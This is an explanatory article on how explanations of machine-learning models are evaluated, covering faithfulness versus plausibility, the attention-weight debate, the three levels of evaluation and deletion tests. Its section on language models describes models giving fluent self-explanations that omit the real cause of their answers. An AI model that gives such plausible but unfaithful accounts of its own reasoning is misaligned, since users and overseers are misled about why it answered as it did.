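# Faithfulness and plausibility: how explanations of AI models are tested

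## What is the difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the function, compares the outputs with the desired ones, and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the difference. The trained model takes a new input, such as an image or a sentence, and returns one or more numbers. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Each number it returns is usually an output score, which is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the input belongs to a category. For example, a classifier for chest X-rays might return 0.95 for "pneumonia".

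A model's parameters, which can number in the millions or billions, don't help a doctor understand why the score came out at 0.95. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore built many methods that produce a short, readable explanation of an output. Such an explanation can sound right without describing what the model computed, and much of the field's work goes into tests for this.

### Four kinds of explanation

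Three of the kinds of explanation that researchers test most often are feature attributions, rationales and written descriptions. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses the example of a model that classifies the film review "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative. A feature attribution gives every word a score for its contribution to that output, perhaps a large one for "boring" and a small opposing one for "ok". A rationale is a part of the input offered as the reason, here the words "was boring", without scores. A written description gives the reason in free text: the reviewer found the film dull, and the praise for its looks is too faint to outweigh that. People and programs also write such descriptions of single parts of a network, to summarise what each part responds to.

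A circuit is a subgraph of a model's internal components that is claimed to carry out one behaviour. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) proposed one for an image model with 144 attention heads, each of which distributes a fixed total weight over the patches of an image. On one chest X-ray, a single head put 34.6% of its weight on the patch where the hospital's software had stamped text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi call this head the most visible carrier of an "annotation-reading circuit".

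### Where the two terms come from

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separated descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as the chosen format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some accuracy to suit the reader's expectations, expertise or patience. For example, a decision tree, which is a flow chart of questions, can be fitted to imitate a more complex model. A tree 40 levels deep may imitate the model well but be unreadable, and cutting it at level 10 makes it more persuasive but less exact. Herman worried that if researchers grade explanations by asking people, a person with a mistaken idea of the problem will reward explanations that contain the same mistake, and that this bias will spread as the field publishes and copies the top-scoring methods.

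Current usage follows *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) keeps both terms and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as making a better decision.

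Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model actually reached the prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The judge would at least be suspicious of a strange explanation, but nothing would prompt the judge to check a convincing one.

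### An X-ray classifier that depends on the hospital's stamp

The same problem occurs in real chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled radiographs from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a random image with pneumonia ranks above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing. A network trained to identify the hospital from the image was correct more than 99.9% of the time for both systems. The pneumonia network trained on the pooled data reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Zech and colleagues could not identify every feature that revealed the hospital.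 In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, COVID-19 classifiers showed the same weakness, losing half of their predictive performance on images from new hospitals.

A toy version makes the two properties exact, because the whole computation fits on one line. Let the pneumonia score be

score = 0.05 + 0.85 × stamp + 0.05 × opacity

where "stamp" is 1 if the image carries the code of a hospital with many pneumonia patients and 0 otherwise, and "opacity" is 1 if there is a cloudy area in the lung. An image with both scores 0.95. Here are two feature attributions for it, side by side.

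| | Faithful, implausible | Plausible, unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Share given to the stamp | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Share given to the lung | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Likely reaction of a radiologist | The explanation tool is broken | The model has learned medicine |
| Implied score for the same lungs without the stamp | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Actual score for the same lungs without the stamp | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Suppose a model relies on a mark that the scanner stamps on X-rays. An attribution that highlights the mark looks broken, but it would warn a clinic whose scanner adds no mark. A radiologist asked to choose between this attribution and a more plausible one would very likely choose wrongly because of their expertise in reading X-rays.

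### The dispute over attention weights

Nobody has the one-line formula for a real network, and for some years many language researchers used attention weights as a substitute. In the networks they studied, an encoder turns each word t of a text into a list of numbers h_t. An attention module then gives each word a positive weight α_t, with the weights summing to 1, and the model predicts from the weighted sum Σ α_t h_t. Papers often displayed the weights as a heat map over the text and presented the words with the highest weights as the reason for the output.

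Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention heat maps faithfully explain a model's output. If they do, the attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different outputs. To test agreement, they compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient (how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input) and by leave-one-out (how much the output changes when the word is deleted). They used a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For a recurrent network on film reviews, the correlation averaged 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On one newsgroup task, the figures fell to around 0.1. For a simpler encoder that handles each word separately, the correlation with gradients on the film reviews rose to about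 0.65. This fits their diagnosis that a recurrent encoder mixes every word into every hidden state h_t, so a weight on position t is not a weight on word t alone.

For the other test, they changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. Then, for each text, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the model's attention was on "waste", but substitute weights that favoured "was" gave the same score, 0.01. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the score, so pointing to "waste" as the explanation is misleading. There were exceptions. In hospital notes for patients with diabetes, for example, a few telltale words determined the prediction, and moving attention away from them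 changed it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the substitute weights, which came from a separate search on each text rather than from a trained attention module. A long review has well over a hundred weights to adjust, and the search had to preserve only a single output number, so its success was unsurprising. They also argued that finding another set of weights that works shows only that the original is "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation".

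They proposed four tests of their own:

- Freeze all weights to be equal and retrain. On the two news datasets performance hardly dropped (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one, where 1 is perfect), so these datasets cannot decide the question: "attention is not explanation if you don't need it."
- Train the same model from eight random starting points, to see how much attention varies anyway. For diabetes-negative notes it varied a great deal, which makes the divergent substitute weights look less remarkable.
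- Hand the finished weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. With the original weights it scored 0.753 on diabetes notes, against 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
- Train a whole second model to match the original's outputs while pushing its attention away. Such models exist for all four remaining datasets, though their attention strayed less far than in the text-by-text search. Given to the simpler network, their weights usually did badly (0.503 on diabetes notes), with one anemia dataset as the exception.

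So Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed part of the argument they were disputing, the claim that a complete model with the same outputs and clearly different attention can exist. Their strongest positive evidence, from the simpler network, shows that trained attention picks out words that are informative about the answer, but not that the original network relied on those words. They concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that anyone looking for the single faithful explanation should hesitate to rely on attention.

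Researchers still disagree about whether attention weights can explain a model's output. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that other researchers have asked why anyone should care whether attention is faithful when methods built to measure importance already exist. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, call the formal arguments against attention incorrect and defend a filtered version of the weights, which they say has a causal role in the output.

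Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested an attention head in an image model by painting realistic tissue over the text stamped on X-rays. In the images where the head had focused on the corner, its weight on the lungs rose 1.52-fold on average. They then switched the head off in a classifier trained for chest diagnosis. The predicted label changed in 10 of 200 images, about as often where the head had focused on the corner as where it had not. Switching off two more heads as well doubled the number of changes, again with no difference between the groups. They conclude that other components carry the same signal. But the results fit equally well with the head playing no part in the diagnosis, because the experiment showed that painting over the text changes the head's weights and did not show that those weights affect the output.

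### What the tests take for granted

Jacovi and Goldberg looked at how researchers had been testing faithfulness and found three assumptions underneath, which they set out without vouching for them.

The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, where "reasoning" means the process that leads to the output. So a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently although they always agree. Wiegreffe and Pinter's second model is a test of this type. The assumption is weak in cases like the X-rays. A classifier that depends on the stamp and one that depends on the lungs could agree on every image from two hospitals where stamp and disease coincide, but a faithful method should explain them differently.

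The prediction assumption applies the same idea to one model given similar inputs. If the outputs are similar, the model's reasoning should be similar too, and so should the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search under this assumption. Other researchers add a constant to every input value and check whether the explanation changes while the output stays the same. This is awkward to do with text because words can't be changed by small amounts.

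The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heat maps rely on this assumption, as do tests that delete the top-ranked words and measure how the model's score changes. It holds exactly in the toy formula above, which is a sum. It fails for "not bad", where neither word contributes independently.

Most papers used these assumptions to declare a method unfaithful after finding one case where it violated an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was a dead end, because an explanation simplifies the model and so is bound to depart from it on some inputs. Every method will fail such a test if someone looks hard enough. They wanted faithfulness to be judged by degree, since a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful in one region of the inputs. They left open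 how to measure the degree.

### Why people cannot grade faithfulness

They argue that a test of faithfulness should never rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who know how the model works don't need the explanation, and people who don't know can only report whether it looks right. They also rule out measuring how well users perform with the explanation, and illustrate the problem with a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation.

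The same objection applies to scoring explanations against human annotations, though this looks more objective. Typically, people mark the region of an image or the sentence of a text that justifies the correct answer, and an explanation scores well if it picks out the same part. The annotators know nothing about the model, so their marks show what a person would rely on. The problem is clearest when the model gives a wrong answer, because a faithful explanation should then miss the marks.

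In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits. Each digit's score is a sum of weight times pixel value, so these products give an exact attribution. This attribution got 100% on the Pointing Game, which measures how often the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object. Wang and Wang then changed the weights on the top-left pixel so that it contributed the most to every digit's score. This raised all the scores by the same amount, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The attribution was still exact, but its Pointing Game result dropped to 0%.

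One could object that a pixel that raises all ten scores equally doesn't affect which digit wins, so an explanation of the choice could fairly leave it out. That objection doesn't apply to the hospital stamp, which does decide the output. In that case, a method that always outlined the lungs, whatever the model, would get a perfect annotation score, while the faithful attribution would get zero. The annotation score agrees with faithfulness when a model happens to rely on what people expect, which is probably why the flaw went unnoticed for so long.

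### Explanations that language models write

Large language models can explain their own answers fluently. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the way developers build these models favours plausibility. Training on trillions of words of human writing rewards text, including explanations, that resembles what a person would write. Developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model toward responses that human raters prefer. Raters can see whether an explanation is coherent but can't see the computation behind it, so this stage also rewards plausibility. Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that this makes explanations less faithful, but they don't measure the effect. It is harder to dispute that neither stage rewards faithfulness, since neither compares the explanation with the computation.

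In one invented example, a model predicts epilepsy risk from medical records. It attributes its prediction to white blood cell count and serotonin levels, and a physician accepts this, but the prediction actually depends on the number of days since the last visit. In a real exchange, a model was asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. It answered yes and explained that throw-ins are common in football and well within such a player's abilities. When the two answer options were swapped, it answered no and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws, not midfielders like Silva. Each explanation sounds plausible by itself, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that had changed.

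## What kinds of evidence can show that an explanation is good?

A researcher who calls an explanation good may mean that it is faithful, that people find it convincing, or that it helps them with a task. Each claim needs its own evidence. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that the field mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, based on who takes part and what they do.

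### Three levels of evaluation

In application-grounded evaluation, researchers observe the intended users doing the real task. If a tool is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researchers measure whether the explanations help them catch errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much another person's explanations help with the same task. This is the hardest level to carry out, because experts have little time and the experiment needs careful design. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, researchers in that area rarely attempt it. A good result is strong evidence that the explanations help these users with this task. It is much weaker evidence about other users or tasks, and it doesn't show why the explanations helped.

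Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, usually with lay people. This makes it cheaper and allows more participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a few such tasks:

- Forced choice: people see two explanations and pick the better one.
- Forward simulation: people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
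- Counterfactual simulation: people see an input, its output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

Experiments with simplified tasks can isolate one factor, such as which explanation formats people understand under time pressure. They can't show that the same formats would help on a hospital ward, because the simplified task may leave out what matters most there.

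Functionally grounded evaluation uses no experiments with people. Researchers instead compute a formal property of an explanation, such as the number of rules it contains. This takes little time or money and works for thousands of explanations at once, but it doesn't show that the property matters to anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend it mainly for properties that experiments with people have already validated, for methods that are still immature, and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

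That advice follows from their definition of interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a human can understand. It doesn't apply to faithfulness, because people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. Experiments on the model provide direct evidence of faithfulness, while user studies are a proxy.

### One heat map at all three levels

The experiments below again use the toy pneumonia classifier and the X-ray that scores 0.95. They are invented, but each has a standard design. One method produces the faithful attribution as a heat map (0.85 for the stamp, 0.05 for the lung), and another produces the plausible one, with these numbers reversed.

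At the functional level, a program covers the stamp and the score falls by 0.85, to 0.10. When it restores the stamp and covers the cloudy area instead, the score falls by 0.05. Both drops match the stamp map rather than the lung map. The test takes seconds, but it doesn't show whether a radiologist would understand the stamp map or act on it. Scoring the maps against radiologists' outlines of the lungs is also functionally grounded, since nobody takes part when the program runs, but it measures plausibility, and the lung map would score higher. So the level of a test doesn't determine whether it measures faithfulness or plausibility.

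At the human-grounded level, volunteers choosing between the maps would probably pick the lung map, since most people know that pneumonia affects the lungs. Forward simulation could reverse the ranking. Given an X-ray with cloudy lungs and no stamp, volunteers who had learned from lung maps would expect a high score, but the actual score is 0.10. Volunteers who had learned from stamp maps would correctly expect a low score. If the stamp and the cloudiness always appeared together in the test images, both groups would predict equally well and the experiment would not reveal the difference between the maps.

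An application-grounded trial would have radiologists diagnose patients with the score alone, with the score and one of the maps, and perhaps with a colleague's marks on the image. In hospitals where the stamp and the disease coincide, the classifier would usually be right, and the lung map might do best just because it led radiologists to accept the classifier's answers. In a clinic without stamps, the classifier would miss pneumonia. The stamp map would then give radiologists a reason to ignore the score, while the lung map would make a wrong score look well founded. Only such a trial could show that patients benefit, but its result would depend on where the researchers ran it.

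Asking an expert whether a few heat maps look right gives much weaker evidence than any of these experiments. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Unifying VXAI*, a review that sorts the automatic tests from 362 publications into 41 groups. A strange map could come from a faulty explanation method applied to a sound model, or from a faithful method applied to a flawed model. A sensible map is just as ambiguous, because the model and the method may both be working or may both have failed.

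### Breaking quality into properties

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed papers from twelve computer science conferences and divided the quality of an explanation into twelve properties. They call faithfulness "correctness" and plausibility "coherence".

| Property | Meaning | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is faithful to the model | Delete a feature and compare the change in output with the feature's score |
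| Completeness | The explanation covers the model's behaviour | Give the model only the highlighted part and check whether its decision stays the same |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Compare explanations for two models that always give the same outputs |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Add slight noise to the input and compare |
| Contrastivity | The explanation distinguishes this output from others | Compare the heat maps for two categories |
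| Covariate complexity | The features in the explanation make sense to people | Check whether a feature always matches the same labelled concept |
| Compactness | The explanation is short | Count its features or rules |
| Composition | The format is clear | Compare generated example images with real ones |
| Confidence | The explanation includes accurate uncertainty | Compare the uncertainty estimates with measured changes in output |
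| Context | The explanation suits the user's needs | Estimate how hard it would be for the user to act on it |
| Coherence | The explanation fits people's knowledge and beliefs | Compare it with human annotations |
| Controllability | The user can correct or adjust the explanation | Measure the improvement after user feedback |

All of these tests except the last can run without participants, so they belong to the functional level, even the ones for properties that concern the user. For example, to estimate how hard an explanation is to act on, a program can assign a difficulty score to each change that a loan applicant would have to make, with an infinite score for becoming younger. These scores are guesses about users, and a study with real applicants could overturn them. Among tests with people, Nauta and colleagues link forward simulation to completeness, continuity, compactness, composition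 and context. They link satisfaction ratings to coherence and several of the same properties, but they don't list correctness for either test.

The properties of a good explanation can conflict. A printout of every parameter and operation in a network would be complete, but nobody could read it. People can also mistake one test for another. Researchers often fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate a complex one, and report how often the two agree. Nauta and colleagues stress that this agreement does not measure correctness, because two models can produce the same outputs in different ways, though papers sometimes present it as if it did.

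Nauta and colleagues describe two more direct ways to test correctness. One is to run the explanation method on a model simple enough to read, as Wang and Wang did with their linear digit classifier. The other is to build a dataset in which only one feature can give the answer, such as artificial flowers whose classes differ only in colour, and check whether the explanation points to the coloured area. The flower test assumes that the model learned the intended rule, so Nauta and colleagues advise first checking that the model performs well. Even a model with perfect accuracy could be using another cue that the designers left in by accident.

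In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a shorter list for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms that produce a model's behaviour. Most of their measures start from an intervention, in which researchers replace the signals in some of the model's internal components with reference values. Let M measure how well the model performs a behaviour, and let S be the components that supposedly matter. The intervention effect on an input is M for the intact model minus M after the signals in S are replaced.

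| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the components' causal effects? | Correlation between scores and intervention effects | Functional |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of inputs with an intervention effect above a threshold | Functional |
| Stability | Do the findings survive a new random seed, new settings or a paraphrase? | Average similarity of the results across seeds | Functional |
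| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Necessity: 1 − (M without S ÷ M for the intact model) | Functional |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Accuracy at predicting the model with the explanation, minus accuracy without it | Human-grounded |

For example, if M is 0.80 for the intact model and 0.20 without S, the necessity score is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. Barez and colleagues also suggest measuring how much more often people fix a model's errors when they have the explanation, so the last row can reach the application level too. It does so if those people are the model's own developers and the errors are real, because they are then doing the real task.

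Barez and colleagues say that no single dimension is enough. For example, a method that always highlighted the lungs would be perfectly stable but could be wrong about every model. Another of their measures for the human dimension is whether people interpret the same explanation the same way, but people can also agree on a misreading.

Barez and colleagues also suggest priorities for four common kinds of method, including circuit discovery. The priorities for human studies concern how consistently people and models describe a component, or what confounding factors might be present. None is a prediction or repair task, although the general protocol includes both. Because human studies are slow and expensive, which they list among the limits of their framework, researchers who follow the shorter list of priorities may well skip those tasks.

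### How often researchers test explanations with people

Nauta and colleagues reviewed the evaluations in 312 papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning selected examples that looked reasonable. Quantitative evaluations appeared in 58% of the papers and user studies in 22%. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, or about one paper in twenty overall. The share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Of the papers with quantitative tests, 73 measured only one of the twelve properties, often coherence, which means that much of the apparent progress in measurement was in measuring plausibility.

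A later count by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, gave a far lower figure. They worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, searched the titles and abstracts for terms such as "human feedback" or "user interview", and read the 253 papers that matched. Of these, 128 included a human evaluation, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

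The 0.7% figure is best treated as a minimum. The search looks for words like "human" or "user" just before words like "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but "study" isn't on the list. It would therefore miss an abstract that mentions only "a user study", as well as any paper that describes its participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. But the 22% in the earlier review is about thirty times their figure, partly because the two groups counted different things. Nauta and colleagues looked at new methods at leading conferences, whereas the Scopus search also includes papers that merely mention explainable AI in the abstract.

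The quality of the 128 evaluations is also a problem. Thirteen papers didn't report the number of participants, and many relied on students even when the intended users were specialists such as doctors or pilots. Some only asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, yes or no. Others compared the new explanation with an obviously bad one that contained grammatical or logical errors. Both methods measure plausibility at best, so more studies like these wouldn't improve the evidence much.

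Suh and colleagues call testing with people the gold standard for claims of explainability, while Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness. These positions are compatible if researchers follow Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the type of evaluation should match the claim. Under this rule, researchers would test heat maps with radiologists to show that the maps help them, and intervene on the model to show that the maps are faithful.

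### Do proxy tasks predict results on the real task?

Because testing on real tasks is expensive, it matters whether simplified tasks give the same results. To settle this, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table recording how well each explanation method performs on each real task. They admitted that the table would be expensive to fill, because every cell needs an experiment in a real application. Researchers could then use it to look for the factors that make a method work.

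Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared two kinds of explanation in a small study, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. For half of the meals, it explained its judgment by showing four photographs of plates it treated as similar. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients it had supposedly recognised.

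In the proxy experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 people made the decision about the meal themselves. Of these, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with both types of explanation.

| | Similar photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
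| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding about the meal** | | |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred and trusted different kinds of explanation on the two tasks. On the real task, they preferred the ingredient lists even though they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. Explanations did improve overall accuracy, which was 46% without the AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with explanations. The AI alone was about as accurate as people who had explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

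They suspect that the difference comes from mental effort. Someone who has to predict the AI's decision must study the explanation, while someone who has to judge a meal can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a third study, 11 people made the meal decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task, which fits this explanation if talking made them pay closer attention.

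The evidence is stronger for preference than for performance. The explanation types tied on accuracy in the proxy task, and the real task also showed no significant overall difference between them. A gap appeared only when the AI was wrong, which happened about three times per participant for each type. The study does undermine the habit of choosing an explanation format by asking people which one they like. It doesn't test faithfulness, because the AI was simulated and there was no trained model for the explanations to describe.

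The main tests of explanations fall into the three levels as follows. Several can move between levels, depending on who takes part.

| Test | Question | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the marked features | Does the output depend on the features that the explanation marks? | Functional |
| Retraining after removal | Can a new model do the task without those features? | Functional |
| Removing or isolating a rationale | Does the highlighted passage account for a text model's answer? | Functional |
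| Control on an untrained model | Does the explanation depend on what the model learned? | Functional |
| Axioms and theorems | Which properties can a method guarantee? | Functional, by proof |
| Circuit tests | Do these components carry out the behaviour? | Functional |
| Scoring written descriptions | Does the description match what a part of the network does? | Functional, or human-grounded if people do the scoring |
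| Prediction studies | Can someone with the explanation predict the output? | Human-grounded, or functional if another model predicts |
| Fault-finding studies | Do explanations help people find a model's faults? | Human-grounded, or application-grounded with real users and faults |
| Meta-evaluation | Do the faithfulness metrics measure faithfulness? | Functional |
| Decision studies | Do people make better decisions with the explanation? | Application-grounded if the users and the task are real |

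## Does removing the features an explanation marks as important change the prediction?

Covering the stamp and then the lung showed which heat map of the toy pneumonia classifier was faithful. Researchers can test real networks in much the same way, by hiding the features an explanation marks as important and recording what happens to the output. This is called the deletion test, or pixel flipping when the features are pixels.

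### How the deletion test works

1. Record the model's score for the category it predicts.
2. Rank the features by their attribution, highest first. In images, the features are usually small square patches.
3. Replace the top feature with a fill value that stands for its absence, such as black, and record the new score.
4. Replace the next feature as well, record the score again, and carry on down the ranking.
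5. Plot the scores and summarise the curve in one number.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a blackbird on snow a score of 0.90 for "blackbird". A researcher divides the photograph into four patches. Two show only snow, one shows the bird's head, and one shows its body. Map A ranks the snow patches as more important than the bird patches, and map B does the reverse. The researcher hides patches by painting them black.

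| Patches hidden | Score in map A's order | Score in map B's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean drop from 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

Map A's drops are 0.40, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.80, which average 0.64. Map B's average is 0.45. Both curves end at 0.10 because the whole image is black by then, but the curve falls faster with map A's order, so map A does better on this test.

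The mean drop is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, defined it as

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], summed over k = 0, …, L and averaged over all images

where f is the score, x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k of the L steps. The sum includes step 0, where the drop is always zero, so this formula gives 0.51 and 0.36 for the two maps. Other versions leave out step 0, as the table does. The ranking of the maps is the same either way, but the raw numbers differ between papers for this reason alone.

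Samek and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on whether a heat map looked right to people. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections. In each image, they filled 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of the image, with random colours, and they repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. As a control, they also hid squares in random order, because damaging any part of an image tends to lower the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network until every pixel has a share, had the largest AOPC on all three collections. Several of the researchers had developed that method. On one collection of scenes, heat maps made from gradients did worse than random order.

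### Removing the least important features first

That experiment hid the most relevant squares first. Researchers can also hide the least relevant squares first, in which case a good map keeps the score high for as long as possible. The two orders can give different results when features are redundant. For example, the network may be able to recognise the bird from either the head or the body alone. If researchers hide the most relevant squares first, hiding the top-ranked part doesn't change the score, so even a perfect map looks weak at first. Hiding the least relevant squares first avoids this, because the score falls only once both parts are hidden.

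*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed a popular pair of tests for images. Deletion hides the most important pixels first and measures the area under the curve of the model's score, where a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. With the same fill for hidden pixels, insertion produces the same images as hiding the least important pixels first, but in reverse order.

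RISE itself is an explanation method that hides random parts of an image thousands of times and gives high importance to pixels that were visible when the model's score was high. On the ResNet50 network, it beat the three other methods in the comparison on both tests, with 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, against next best figures of 0.122 and 0.694.

Other methods do well on only one of the tests. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It favours deletion because the first altered images are still close to the real one, whereas insertion begins far from it. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. When Zhang and McMillan (2025) compared methods on the VGG16 network in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, it had the best deletion score (0.039) and the worst insertion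 score (0.098). A review, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), found that the curve for Integrated Gradients fell fastest at first and then levelled off. The review connects this to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in small, specific ways that make a network give a wrong answer. A steep early drop can therefore come from pixels that easily disrupt the network when changed, even if they contributed little to the original answer.

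### What should stand for a missing feature?

Map A's better result in the blackbird example was suspicious because the map ranked the snow above the bird. Black paint hides the pale background that makes the bird stand out, but it hardly changes the black feathers. If the researcher used white paint instead, the scores in map A's order might be 0.85, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10, because white squares barely alter the snow. In map B's order, they might be 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The mean drop would then be 0.36 for map A and 0.69 for map B, so map B would do better even though the model, the photograph and both maps are the same.

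No fill is neutral, and each common choice has a weakness:

| Fill | Where researchers have used it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One constant colour | Deletion in RISE | Hides little if the feature already has that colour, and adds sharp edges |
| Random colours | The original AOPC experiments | Creates textures that photographs rarely contain |
| Blur | Insertion in RISE | The network can often work out the missing detail from the surroundings |
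| Each region's mean colour | Some occlusion methods | Leaves much of the information visible |
| Inpainting, which continues the surrounding image | The 2020 review | Can paint the evidence back in |

*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared the mean-colour fill with seven others, including white, black, pink and random colours. The mean colour hid less information than any single colour, and the gap grew as the regions shrank, because small regions are already nearly uniform.

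Petsiuk and colleagues chose what to put in place of missing pixels partly by comparing results. Blurring a small region hardly lowered the model's score, so they used a constant value for deletion. For insertion, they started from a blurred image because they worried that an oval region on a plain background could make the network predict a balloon. The blurred start reduced that problem and raised every method's insertion score. These choices are sensible, but a large drop doesn't prove that a constant fill removes information better, because the grey or black square may itself cause part of the drop.

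*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes the choice of replacement part of the definition of AOPC. It averages the score over a stated distribution of replacements, so a black fill and a blurred fill measure different quantities. Attribution methods depend on a similar choice, the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list zeros, the average input, a training example and a blurred image as common baselines, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. An attribution map computed against a black baseline may therefore have an advantage in a test that paints patches black.

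### The out-of-distribution objection

A photograph with black squares is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the images the model was trained on. The score may fall because the input is strange, even if the hidden feature was unimportant. Wang and Wang ran pixel flipping, replacing pixels with zeros and with random noise, and concluded that lost information and the oddness of isolated pixels both contribute to the drop.

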